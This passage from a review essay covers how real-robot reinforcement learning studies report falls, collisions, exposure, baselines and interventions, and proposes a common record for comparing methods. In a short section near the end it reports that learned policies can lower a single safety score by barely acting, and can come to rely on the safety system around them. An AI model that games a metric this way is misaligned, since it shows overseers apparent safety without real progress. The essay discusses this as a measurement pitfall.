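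A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few runs went very badly, because no run can have fewer than zero falls. For example, nine runs with about 1,300 falls each and one with about 16,750 would produce these figures, and none of the ten would be close to the mean of 2,852.

A hardware study with three runs could easily miss such an outlier. If one run in ten goes badly, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will. In the example, the baseline would then average about 1,300 falls per run, compared with about 6,450 if one of the three went badly. The published difference between this baseline and a safer method could therefore change fivefold depending on which runs the laboratory happened to get.

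Ten runs are not always enough for a reliable average either. Daneshmand and colleagues also report an average of 1,298 falls in another batch of ten simulated runs, for what appears to be the same baseline with the same settings. The two averages differ by a factor of 2.2, but the runs within each batch vary so much that chance can easily explain the difference.

The USB sessions were much more consistent, possibly because each lasted only three hours and started from the same successful demonstrations. The simulated HalfCheetah runs started from scratch and lasted 8 million steps, or about 111 hours of motion, which gave a policy more time to go wrong. A laboratory planning a long run from scratch should not assume that three runs will agree as closely as the USB sessions did.

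### How much tuning the baseline receives

A baseline can look dangerous because its settings are poorly suited to the task. Researchers usually know their own method better and may spend more time adjusting it. Daneshmand and colleagues used shared settings for SafeExplorer and the recovery-based baselines in their main comparison, then tuned two of those baselines in a separate simulated experiment. They tried three values of one setting for each.

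In the Recovery RL baseline, a recovery policy takes over when the robot moves a set distance from its normal pose. When this distance was doubled on HalfCheetah, the average number of falls dropped from 2,852 to 1,557 and the reward rose from 1,500 to 3,544. The runs varied too much to establish that the change reduced falls, but the default setting had evidently made the baseline look worse at the task.

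The other baseline, based on the method of Yang and colleagues, subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the recovery policy was in control. With the penalty tuned to three times its default, this baseline averaged 738 falls and a reward of 4,427, compared with 15 falls and a reward of 3,855 for SafeExplorer. The difference in reward was within the normal variation between runs. Tuning therefore weakened the case that SafeExplorer performs better on HalfCheetah, but not the case that it is safer.

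On the simulated Go1, the comparison with Recovery RL was less certain:

| Method (simulated Go1) | Takeover distance | Falls per run | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovery RL baseline | 0.05 | 1,566 ± 1,033 | 3,088 |
| Recovery RL baseline | 0.10 | 2,132 ± 2,164 | 2,895 |
| Recovery RL baseline | 0.20 | 2,963 ± 1,911 | 3,808 |
| SafeExplorer | 0.15 | 830 ± 216 | 5,509 |

SafeExplorer had the fewest falls and the highest reward. However, Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim a clear difference in falls from the baseline at its two shorter takeover distances, where they report p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods had the same true average. Recalculating from the averages and spreads in the table gives about 0.05 and 0.09, which is stronger evidence but still not significant at the 5% level. With ten runs of each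 method, even a nearly twofold difference in falls can be hard to distinguish from chance.

These baselines also differ from the published algorithms they are named after. Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt both within PPO and gave them the same recovery policy and type of takeover rule as SafeExplorer. Their version of Recovery RL lacks the learned safety critic that was central to the original method. This design makes it easier to see how the treatment of recovery data affects learning, but does not show whether SafeExplorer is safer than the original Recovery RL.

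Tuning on this scale would be impractical on a real robot. The Go1 experiments alone took 59 training runs, equivalent to about 2,600 hours of motion, and the robot fell about 168,000 times. For a hardware study, researchers can instead tune the baselines in simulation and fix the settings before the first real session. They should tune their own method the same way, because tuning it on the real robot would give it extra hardware trials that the baselines didn't get.

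## What real-robot papers report and leave out

A fair comparison of two methods needs event counts, training time, a baseline and repeated runs. Real-robot papers often report only some of these, and which ones they report varies from paper to paper.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) makes a related criticism of how papers report tests of finished policies. Success rate is the dominant measure, especially in physical experiments, and papers commonly give it with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or the failures observed. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey more closely related to training, recommends that researchers report at least task success, constraint violations and their severity, efficiency, and the variation between repeated runs. It also recommends that they report how they tuned their methods, including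 the range of settings they searched. These recommendations don't show how often researchers report such details.

### Ten hardware studies side by side

The table below compares ten studies that trained on physical arms, legged robots and small cars. Nine date from 2025 or 2026. They were chosen to cover different robots and ways of reporting safety, and are not a systematic sample. Several are safety papers, which probably report more about unsafe events than other robot-learning papers do.

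Six of the ten papers have already come up. Of the other four, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had language models develop policies on a fleet of robot arms. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a race car in the set-up that Wendl and colleagues had used. *Gait in Eight* (2025) and *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained four-legged robots to walk.

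"No count" means that neither the main text nor the hardware appendix gives one. A dash leaves the item open.

| Study and robot | Unsafe event | Event count | Exposure | Interventions | Hardware baseline | Runs | Before the run | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu, arm | Forbidden region or excessive force | 15 per session | 3 hours per session | – | Five methods | 3 | 50 failed attempts, 200 recoveries | 83% success |
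| *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, two arms | Stuck or off course | No count | 8–45 minutes per task | Curves only | SERL, HIL-SERL | 5 on one task | 1 demonstration | 50 of 50 on every task |
| Xiao and colleagues, eight two-armed stations | Breach of safe limits | No count | 40 minutes to 5 hours | Automatic resets, no count | A human-assisted method | – | Minutes of recorded successes and failures | 99% success, with retries |
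| Li and colleagues, arm | Failure needing human help | 73.1% fewer than baseline | 50 episodes | Same as events | A method without safeguards | – | 40–80 recorded trajectories | – |
| Luo and colleagues, arms | – | None in main text | 1–2.5 hours on most tasks | Human share of steps | HG-DAgger | – | 20–30 demonstrations | 100 of 100 on each task |
| *Gait in Eight*, four-legged | Fall | 15–43 | 17–40 minutes | Manual resets | Several controllers | – | – | 0.25–0.85 m/s |
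| *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, four-legged | Fall | 0 | About 300 episodes per run | – | – | 5 | – | 0.3 m/s |
| Lupu and colleagues, four-legged | Interruption or manual stop | Marked on curves | About 1 hour | Marked on curves | Several algorithms | – | – | Walks |
| Wendl and colleagues, car | Collision energy, leaving the area | Cost curve | – | – | Starting policy | 5 | Simulated training or 25,000 real steps | Twice the starting reward |
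| Vignola and colleagues, car | Collision energy | Cost curve, no count | 75 episodes per run | No count | Weaker version of the method | 3 | 25,000 real steps | Reward curve |

Most rows include a measure of final performance, but only three give both the number of unsafe events and the amount of training during which they occurred. Two of those three studies counted falls, which anyone in the room can see. Counting excessive forces requires a sensor, a threshold and a rule for when to count a contact as two events instead of one.

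### Automatic help from one demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* replaces the person who corrects the robot in HIL-SERL with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. Its system, AutoSERL, trained a Franka arm to insert a plug and a USB connector. It also trained a UR5 arm with a robotic hand to hang up three objects and open a drawer. The software takes control, or gives it up for good, under these rules:

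- If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the arm moves back to within 5 mm of it, unless this would take it backwards along the path.
- If the arm advances less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps while near the object, it returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- If an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the software switches off all further help. This rule applies only when every episode starts from the same position.

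After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL's final policies succeeded in all 50 unaided tests on every task. SERL, which started from 20 demonstrations and trained for the same time, succeeded in 20 of 50 tests on the USB connector task, 6 of 50 on one hanging task and none on the other four. AutoSERL also reached a perfect score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

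*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* cites hardware damage and collisions in its introduction as a reason for the research, but its results include no count of either. It does plot automatic interventions for each task, and interprets their decline as a sign that the policy is approaching the demonstrated behaviour. That may be true, but the switch-off rule also forces the count to zero by disabling interventions after one good enough episode. If the arm jams in a later episode, no recovery takes place and the curve stays at zero.

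The rule for detecting a stuck arm measures progress, so an arm that presses too hard while still moving forward doesn't trigger it. Both arms fed force and torque readings to the policy during training, so counting excessive forces would have taken little more than choosing a threshold.

One AutoSERL experiment suggests that a separate count of recoveries would have been useful. When the researchers removed the recovery rule but kept the path guidance, training on the two insertion tasks went worse than with plain SERL. Their explanation is that the guidance can lead the arm into near-failure states. If so, the guidance causes some of the near-failures that the recovery rule then corrects, and only a separate count would show how often.

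*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends reporting outside intervention as rescue, not as prevention by the robot itself. By that standard, each of AutoSERL's recoveries is a rescue of the learning policy, even though no person intervenes.

### An unattended fleet of arms

Xiao and colleagues automated much more of the research. Each of their eight stations has two arms and a *coding agent*, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agents first use human feedback to build software that detects success, resets the scene and keeps the arms within safe limits. They then try training methods without human help, including imitation, RL and hand-written rules, and copy each other's successful code. The tasks include pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and seating a graphics card in a motherboard.

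In Xiao and colleagues' system, an attempt counts as a failure when an arm leaves its safe limits, and the software resets the scene. The system therefore detects every breach, but the researchers do not report how many there were. They report success, time, the language models' token use, and robot and GPU utilization.

They argue that the fleet can be left unattended because the grippers can apply only a limited force, so a bad contact ends in "a safe stall rather than a hardware-damaging push". This is plausible for a pin that misses its hole, but the other joints of each arm follow position commands, so the gripper's limit would not necessarily soften a blow from the forearm. A record of stalls and repairs would be better evidence that the fleet is safe to leave unattended.

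The published times are enough to estimate exposure. The block task took about five hours with one station and about two hours with eight, which is 16 station-hours. Pin insertion went from a little over 1.5 station-hours to about 5.3. The larger fleet reaches the same result sooner, but with roughly three times as many breaches if they occur at the same rate per station-hour.

That estimate is probably too high because each robot spends more time idle in a larger fleet. Xiao and colleagues measure this with *mean robot utilization*, the fraction of the research time in which a robot is running an experiment. For $N$ stations, the active time is

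$$H_{\text{active}}=N\times H_{\text{wall}}\times\text{MRU}.$$

Readers can estimate the denominator of a breach rate from the paper's plots, but not the numerator.

The success rates are also compatible with many failed attempts. A trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If each attempt independently succeeded 40% of the time, the chance of at least one success in nine attempts would be $1-0.6^9$, or 99%, but the average trial would include about 1.5 failed attempts. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because they consider recovery from failure important, and they point out that their retries are not independent. Their robots may well succeed on the first attempt more than 40% of the time, but a 99% success rate does not show that they do.

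Other failures may happen outside the trials. In the graphics-card task, the reset program grips the card, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position, and a collision on the way might not appear in a log organised by episode. The search for a good pin-insertion policy also went through dozens of ideas, numbered up to at least 76, and the robots had to test the bad ones too.

### Learning times and falls on legged robots

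Two 2022 studies are known for how quickly their four-legged robots learned on hardware. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained one to walk in about 20 minutes. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained one to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour without resets. As with Ha and colleagues' robot, training without resets can still include falls.

*Gait in Eight* lists falls next to training time, which makes it easier to see how many falls came with fast learning. It compares policies that set target positions for the joints with policies that adjust a *central pattern generator*, a program that produces a rhythmic stepping motion. The robot learned the fastest gait, 0.85 metres per second, in 25 minutes and fell 15 times, or 36 times per hour. Two experiments with the pattern generator had almost the same number of falls but different rates.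 In one, the robot fell 38 times in 30 minutes, or 76 times per hour, and in the other it fell 39 times in 17 minutes, or 138 times per hour.

These durations appear to include stops, so the rates per hour of motion would be higher. *Gait in Eight* explains that training took much longer than the robot's learning time because people had to pick the robot up after falls and turn it around at the edge of the area. Safety triggers also stopped the robot, for example when a joint came close to its limit, and the falls column does not include those stops.

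In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, a 60 kg robot completed five training runs without a fall. During training, the method adjusts the weight of the reward for walking relative to the penalties for approaching safety limits. The robot had to drag along an attached support structure, which the researchers set up so that it did not help with balance.

Here, "no falls" is informative because the paper also gives the training time. The first 250 episodes took about 40 minutes. If all five runs lasted 300 episodes, the robot trained for about four hours in total, and the 95% upper limit on its fall rate is about 0.75 per hour. That is far below the rates in *Gait in Eight*, but the comparison is rough because the heavier robot walked at 0.3 metres per second and the robots and methods differed.

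### A safe race car that may touch the tyres

Vignola and colleagues report collisions as energy. Their method trains five neural networks to predict the car's motion and looks for a policy whose expected cost stays within the budget according to all five. Their mathematical guarantees apply to a different version, which uses a statistical model instead of neural networks.

The hardware baseline uses the same starting data and models but limits only the average predicted cost. It had higher costs during training. This baseline partly supplies the comparison missing from Wendl and colleagues' car experiments, but it tests one design decision and does not compare the method with another group's algorithm.

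Vignola and colleagues conclude that their method "maintains safety at all times", meaning that the cost stayed within a budget of 15. They set this budget to allow minor contacts with the tyres, so the claim does not rule out collisions. They had also collected 25,000 steps of driving data beforehand, about seven minutes at 60 steps a second. A cautious policy drove the car during this time, so there may have been few collisions, but they do not report the number.

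### Five recurring omissions

AutoSERL reports success only for its final policies, which succeeded in all 300 tests, 50 on each of six tasks. These results don't cover the 154 minutes of training, when a collision was most likely.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a method that corrects a drone's unsafe actions while it learns, cutting constraint violations by "over 17 times" compared with one baseline and by five times compared with another. Without counts, a 17-fold reduction could mean one violation instead of 17 or 1,000 instead of 17,000. The two ratios show that one baseline had more than three times as many violations as the other, so the reported reduction depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

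Shithil and Liu's learning curves for their real arm come from one representative session. This does little harm because they also report the average number of unsafe events and its spread over all three sessions. Without those figures, readers would have to trust that the session was typical.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measures safety in simulation and demonstrates performance on hardware. It presents a method for exploring around unknown objects without knocking them over. The method learns which movements are safe instead of training a policy. In 55 simulated trials, a cautious version never tipped an object past the limit, while a baseline that ignored randomness did so in 28. On hardware, a Franka arm pushed past weighted crisp tubes in two arrangements and kept them all within the limit.

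In simulation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 5%. If the hardware result represents two trials, its upper limit is about 78%. The hardware baseline was also easier to beat, because it went straight for the goal without accounting for the objects' safety. Shinde and colleagues reasonably describe their hardware experiments as demonstrations. It would be a mistake to quote the simulated violation rate as if it came from the real arm.

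**"No damage" without exposure.** An undamaged robot is much stronger evidence of safety after 200 hours of contact than after two. If damage occurs independently at a steady rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 1.5 incidents per hour after two undamaged hours and 0.015 after 200. Luo and colleagues' robot assembled a computer that worked, but this evidence of no damage needs the same caution.

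### Inconsistent, incomplete and selective reporting

*Inconsistent reporting* means that studies use different measures. *Gait in Eight* counts falls, and Vignola and colleagues add up collision energy. Each measure suits the robot, but neither can be converted into the other. Even measures with similar names can differ. *UniIntervene++* reports the share of steps that a person controls, while AutoSERL's curves show automatic interventions. *UniIntervene++* also reports the share of time each of its controllers was in charge at several points in training, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

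*Incomplete reporting* leaves out something readers need to interpret a study's results. *ENPIRE*, for example, doesn't report a breach count. A study that counts falls in the usual way but doesn't give the training time is consistent with other studies but still incomplete.

*Selective reporting* means letting the results influence what to publish. Suppose a laboratory compares two equally safe methods on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of favouring the new method by luck. The chance that at least one favours it is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. If the laboratory publishes only that measure, readers see a convincing improvement where none exists. Real safety measures tend to rise and fall together, so the chance would usually be lower.

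Researchers may omit a number because they never recorded it or because they recorded it and considered it irrelevant, so its absence alone is not evidence of selective reporting. Stronger evidence would be a study plan that names a measure missing from the paper, or a training log with unfavourable counts that the paper leaves out. Published code can show which events the software could record, but not what it recorded.

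Leaving out safety measurements is also reasonable when a study is not about safety. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trained robots on eight real tasks to study performance, robustness, the contribution of each component and the quality of human corrections. It mentions safety as the reason for limiting how far the arm could move, but it did not limit the arm's rotation. It would be unfair to judge such a paper as if it had claimed to make training safer.

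Page limits are another reason for leaving out the number of breaches, since a conference paper may have room for only one or two results tables, but this reason is less convincing when a paper has an appendix. The *AutoSERL* appendix lists the permitted range of movement for all six tasks, and the *ENPIRE* appendix includes the processor and memory of each workstation. Either had room for a line with the number of breaches, so it is more likely that the researchers did not think readers would need it.

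## A common record for comparing methods

If researchers do not publish a breach count or training time, better statistics cannot recover it. Existing guidance covers summarising repeated runs, testing physical robots and evaluating learning with few resets, but each piece was written for another purpose and omits part of what happens while a real robot learns.

### What existing guidance asks for

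In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how misleading results can be when researchers train each method only a few times. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate ordinary studies. Getting a reliable median score took 50 to 100 runs, but studies typically use 3 to 10. They recommend reporting interval estimates, plotting the full distribution of scores and publishing every run.

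They also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This works well for game scores, but a safety comparison may depend on a discarded run, such as the very bad one in the earlier HalfCheetah example. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by also reporting the largest violation, but its figures describe policies selected after training, not the training.

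*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* gives advice on evaluating finished policies on physical robots. It recommends writing the success criteria before testing and alternating between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running. In its example of an ambiguous criterion, a robot poured ice into a sink and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper also recommends a checklist that includes collisions. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy collided with nothing in 23 attempts but succeeded in only four.

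*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring what happens during training. Its simulated benchmark, EARL, resets the robot only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. It scores both the policies that training produces and the average reward over all of training. Averaging cost instead of reward would give the cost rate.

EARL also shows how much resets can help. On a peg-insertion task, an algorithm with frequent resets succeeded every time, while the best method with few resets succeeded in 2% of tests. A comparison that ignores resets could therefore credit an algorithm with progress that came from human labour. But EARL fixes the reset interval in advance and doesn't record harm or the reasons for interventions.

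In a newer proposal, Tomilin and colleagues measure training in their simulated benchmark by the area under the reward curve and the average amount by which the cost exceeds its budget. The algorithm P3O had the highest average score for learning quickly but also violated the constraint most. These measures are useful, but a hardware study would also need to report interventions and failures during preparation.

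*CSPO* (2026) measures how often the average cost exceeds its limit, but only after the first 30% of the training budget. In a three-hour hardware run, this rule would exclude the first 54 minutes, when many robots fail most often. *MANIGUARD* (2026), which evaluates manipulation policies, measures the time to the first violation, starting when the robot engages with an object. Otherwise, a robot that did nothing for the first minute would appear to have stayed safe longer.

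### A minimum record

The record below is a synthesis of this guidance and of the gaps described in earlier sections. It is not a published standard.

| Field | Minimum entry |
|---|---|
| Event categories | Definition, threshold, sensor and counting rule for each kind of event |
| Event log | Time, duration and peak reading of each event, and what was controlling the robot |
| Exposure | Steps, episodes, moving hours and wall-clock hours |
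| Interventions | Count and duration of each type, with the operator's written rule |
| Earlier phases | Failures during preparation, with physical and simulated ones separate, and the number of runs that share them |
| Stopping rule | The limit set beforehand and the actual reason each run ended |
| Runs | Every run started, including aborted ones |
| Final performance | Unaided successes, number of attempts and failures during testing |

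The event log is the most useful field because readers can calculate most of the other safety measures from it. With the time of each event and a record of when the robot was moving, they can change the exposure limit or look only at the first hour, which they can't do with only a total, such as 30 collisions.

A definition should be precise enough for another laboratory to apply to its own data. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* suggests signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time. One of the paper's rules requires the gripper to be above a set height whenever the contact signal exceeds 100. Software can check this rule and calculate how close the robot came to breaking it, which helps identify near misses.

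The record needs both the operator's rule for intervening and the actual interventions because operators cannot always follow the rule. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* gives one such rule. The operator completes the first three to five episodes for the robot. Later, if the arm heads in a completely wrong direction, the operator lets it explore within safety boundaries until time runs out. The researchers found that the timing of interventions significantly affected learning, so they used the same operator for all the methods they trained online. They also admit that following the rule strictly is impractical.

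*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* uses automatic guidance and recovery rules, which would need separate lines in the record's entry for interventions by type. Daneshmand and colleagues reported the falls that happened during pretraining, which is a good model for the record's entry on earlier phases.

The list of runs matters because a few runs that agree by chance can give false confidence. When Tomilin and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs from three to five, the 95% interval narrowed on average from about 40% of the mean on either side to 22%. But on two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to be similar.

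### Can industrial standards supply the categories?

Laboratories could look for thresholds in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people. ISO/TS 15066 includes limits on force and pressure for contact with different parts of the human body. A laboratory could use these limits to define one category in the record, excessive contact with a person.

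They are much less useful for the other categories. A force that causes no pain in a person's forearm may still bend a connector pin, and a limit on human contact does not define a fall or a near miss. *ROBOGATE* (2026) notes that the two standards give limited guidance on validating learned policies. It derives fixed thresholds from industrial safety standards, but uses them in tests before deployment, not during training.

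Incident reporting for deployed AI systems provides broader categories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defined both incidents and hazards and then proposed a common reporting framework. A similar distinction would separate a collision from a near miss, but it would not set the force, in newtons, that counts as a collision. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD also found that existing definitions differ on whether near misses count. Robotics laboratories will have to set most thresholds themselves, for each robot and task.

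### Three fair comparisons

The simplest comparison counts events within equal exposure:

1. Before training, choose a unit, such as moving hours, and a limit that every run should reach.
2. Count the events in each run up to that limit.
3. Test each policy at that point, so that readers can see what it has learned.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) call this a fixed-budget comparison in *COCO*, their paper on optimisation software, which searches for the best value of a mathematical function. They prefer to fix the target and compare how quickly each method reaches it, because "half the error" often lacks the clear meaning of "twice as fast". That criticism applies less to collisions, since half as many collisions is easy to interpret. A larger problem is that a robot can have the fewest collisions by moving cautiously and learning nothing.

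The second comparison counts the events before the robot reaches a fixed level of performance. In their 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed measuring the smallest amount of data an algorithm needs to reach a chosen level. The same idea works with unsafe events in place of data:

1. Set the level beforehand, such as success in 16 of 20 unaided attempts.
2. Pause learning at regular intervals and test the current policy.
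3. Find the first of two consecutive tests that the policy passes.
4. Count the training events up to that test, and list failures during tests separately.

Requiring two passes reduces the effect of luck. A policy that succeeds only 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing one such test, but about a 6% chance of passing two in a row.

This comparison suits a laboratory that wants a working robot, but the result depends on the chosen success rate. A method may reach 80% success with few collisions, then cause hundreds more before it reaches 95%.

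For the third comparison, researchers plot each run's success rate in every test against the number of events up to that test, so they don't have to choose a single level. A vertical line at 20 collisions, for example, shows how much each method had learned by then, and a horizontal line at 80% success shows how many collisions each needed to reach that rate. If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method learned more for the same number of events. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many events the laboratory can accept.

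Each run needs its own curve, because an average can hide a run that went badly. Failures during preparation move the curve's starting point to the right. The exposure figures are still necessary because the curve leaves out time, so a method that took weeks to train could look good.

### Runs that never reach the level

Suppose a laboratory trains one method five times. Three runs reach the required level after 12, 18 and 25 collisions. The other two stop at 15 and 40 collisions without reaching it.

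| Treatment of the two unfinished runs | Collisions to reach the level |
|---|---:|
| Leave them out | 18.3 |
| Pretend they reached it when they stopped | 22.0 |
| Divide all collisions by the number of successful runs | 36.7 |

Leaving out runs that stopped before reaching the target makes an unreliable method look efficient. Counting them as finished is also too optimistic, because each would have needed at least as many collisions as it had when it stopped. *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers* (2016) treats such a result as undefined, with the amount already used as a lower limit. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) found that most earlier work in its field had counted stopped runs as finished. Similarly, when Dulac-Arnold and colleagues calculated lost reward in their 2020 study, they treated a run that never converged as if it had converged near the end of training.

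The third treatment adapts a measure called expected running time, which *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) defines as the total effort in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If $X_i$ is the number of events in run $i$, up to the point where it reached the level or stopped, the version for unsafe events is

$$E=\frac{\sum_i X_i}{N_{\text{reached}}}=\frac{12+18+25+15+40}{3}\approx36.7 .$$

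This estimates how many collisions a laboratory should expect if it restarts after every failed run until one succeeds. The laboratory would average two failed runs for every three successful ones.

The result depends heavily on when researchers stop a failing run. If the last run had continued to 100 collisions without success, $E$ would rise to 56.7. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) warns of this sensitivity and notes that the measure is undefined when every run fails. In that case, a paper should report that no run reached the level and how many events each run had.

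Another option is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to software runs stopped before they finished. In the example, one of five runs reaches the level at 12 collisions, leaving 80% short of it. The run that stopped at 15 drops out of the calculation. One of the remaining three reaches the level at 18, so the estimated share still short of it is $0.8\times\tfrac23$, or 53%. Another reaches it at 25, which lowers the estimate to 27%.

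This calculation assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how many more collisions it would have needed. A broken gripper violates that assumption, and a time limit can too, because a robot that collides rarely will run out of time at a low count. A limit on the number of collisions suits the calculation better, provided the laboratory sets it beforehand and applies it to every method.

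Researchers can also compare methods by rank. *Parallel black-box optimization of expensive high-dimensional multimodal functions via magnitude* (2022) describes a test that keeps runs that missed the target and ranks them by how close they came. This avoids inventing a finishing point for those runs, but three runs per method are too few for a strong result. Papers should always report the share of runs that reached the target, because a robot that never moves adds no collisions to $E$ and its failure shows only in that share.

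### The record for the two three-hour runs

The invented runs A and B ranked differently by total than by rate. The record below adds figures, also invented, for interventions, preparation and final success.

| Field | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collisions, each unbroken contact above 20 N | 30 | 18 |
| Steps | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| Episodes | 600 | 200 |
| Moving hours / wall-clock hours | 2.5 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
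| Operator takeovers near the force limit | 4 | 12 |
| Manual resets | 10 | 200 |
| Collisions while collecting recovery data | 0 | 15 |
| Reason for stopping | 3-hour limit | 3-hour limit |
| Runs started with this method | 1 | 1 |
| Final unaided success | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The researchers also paused after every half hour of motion to test the policy. These tests had no collisions and were not part of the three hours.

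| Moving time | Run A: collisions so far | Run A: success | Run B: collisions so far | Run B: success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 hours | 15 | 4 of 20 | 12 | 9 of 20 |
| 1 hour | 25 | 10 of 20 | 18 | 17 of 20 |
| 1.5 hours | 28 | 14 of 20 | – | – |
| 2 hours | 29 | 16 of 20 | – | – |
| 2.5 hours | 30 | 18 of 20 | – | – |

Over the first hour of motion, run A has 25 collisions and run B has 18. If the collisions were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of B's collision rate to A's would be 0.39 to 1.32, which includes 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

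Closer supervision could also explain why run B had fewer collisions. All four takeovers in run A happened during the first hour. If each takeover prevented at most one collision, then without takeovers the arm would have collided 25 to 29 times in run A and 18 to 30 times in run B. These ranges overlap, so the policy in run B may have been no safer than the one in run A.

For a level of 16 successes in 20, run A first passed at two hours, after 29 collisions, and passed again at the next test. Run B passed its last test, after 18 collisions, but ended before a second test, so it counts as unfinished under the two-test rule. Another half hour of motion would probably have shown whether it could pass twice in a row.

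Run B's success is higher than run A's when plotted against collisions, but only if the 15 collisions from preparation are left out. With them included, run B has 9 successes in 20 after 27 collisions, while run A has 10 after 25. By its last test, run B has 33 collisions in total, compared with 30 in run A. If five runs share the recovery data, each counts only three of the preparation collisions, and run B's curve is higher again.

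The record therefore does not show which method is safer. Comparing safety would require more runs with the same operator and takeover rule. However, run B needed far more manual resets, and the final success rates were too similar to separate, so a laboratory with one technician could reasonably choose method A.

### Objections to a common record

A common record can be useful even though robots and tasks differ widely and a humanoid's falls and an arm's collisions can't be measured on one scale. It only has to show how each laboratory counted such events, so that readers can compare methods on the same robot and see when a comparison between robots is unreasonable.

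Conditions change even within one laboratory. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but after the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in none of eight attempts from the same starting positions. Researchers can reduce this problem by alternating short blocks of training between methods, so that wear and changes in the room affect each method.

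Shared hardware would go further. RoboArena (cited in *AnyRank*, 2026) and RoboChallenge (cited in *No Free Checker*, 2026) are 2025 projects for evaluating policies on real robots. Extending such projects to training would be harder, because each method would occupy a robot for hours and might break it. A few standard arms with cheap, replaceable parts would be a realistic place to start.

Logging also takes work, mainly to label failures that sensors miss, since most robots already record their actions and sensor readings. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* points out that an evaluator is usually present anyway and can fill in a checklist during the test. An operator supervising training can do the same, although someone controlling the arm may not have time to write. Laboratories can save time on final tests by using the statistical procedure in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which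 needs fewer trials because it checks results as they arrive and uses more detailed measures than success or failure.

A more serious objection is that publishing counts rewards laboratories for missing events. A laboratory with a sensitive force sensor may report 30 collisions, while one with a poor sensor reports 10 and looks safer. Independent video labelling can expose part of this difference. Suppose the sensor finds 20 collisions, a reviewer who does not know which method is running finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. If the two miss events independently, the estimated total is

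$$\frac{20\times18}{15}=24 .$$

Together they found 23, so they probably missed about one. But both are likely to miss the lightest contacts, so the true total may be higher. The reviewer can watch a random sample of the video. A tenth of Shithil and Liu's 54-hour hardware comparison would be about five and a half hours.

Even with video labelling, researchers still have an incentive to overlook incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Journals and conferences could similarly treat failing to report a count as worse than reporting a high one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that more rigorous reporting tends to produce more modest claims, and suggest that requirements from conferences and reviewers would give researchers a practical reason to adopt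 it.

When safety is reported as a single score, researchers or the learning algorithm can improve the score without making the robot safer. In the simulated driving experiments in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), adding signals from a vision–language model reduced the catastrophe rate on the hardest task from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove.

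Reporting performance next to cost lets readers see such passive behaviour. Researchers also need to report intervention counts, because a learned controller can come to rely on the safety system around it, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn in their 2020 study. To guard against selective reporting, researchers can name the main comparison before training starts and publish the other measures regardless of the results.
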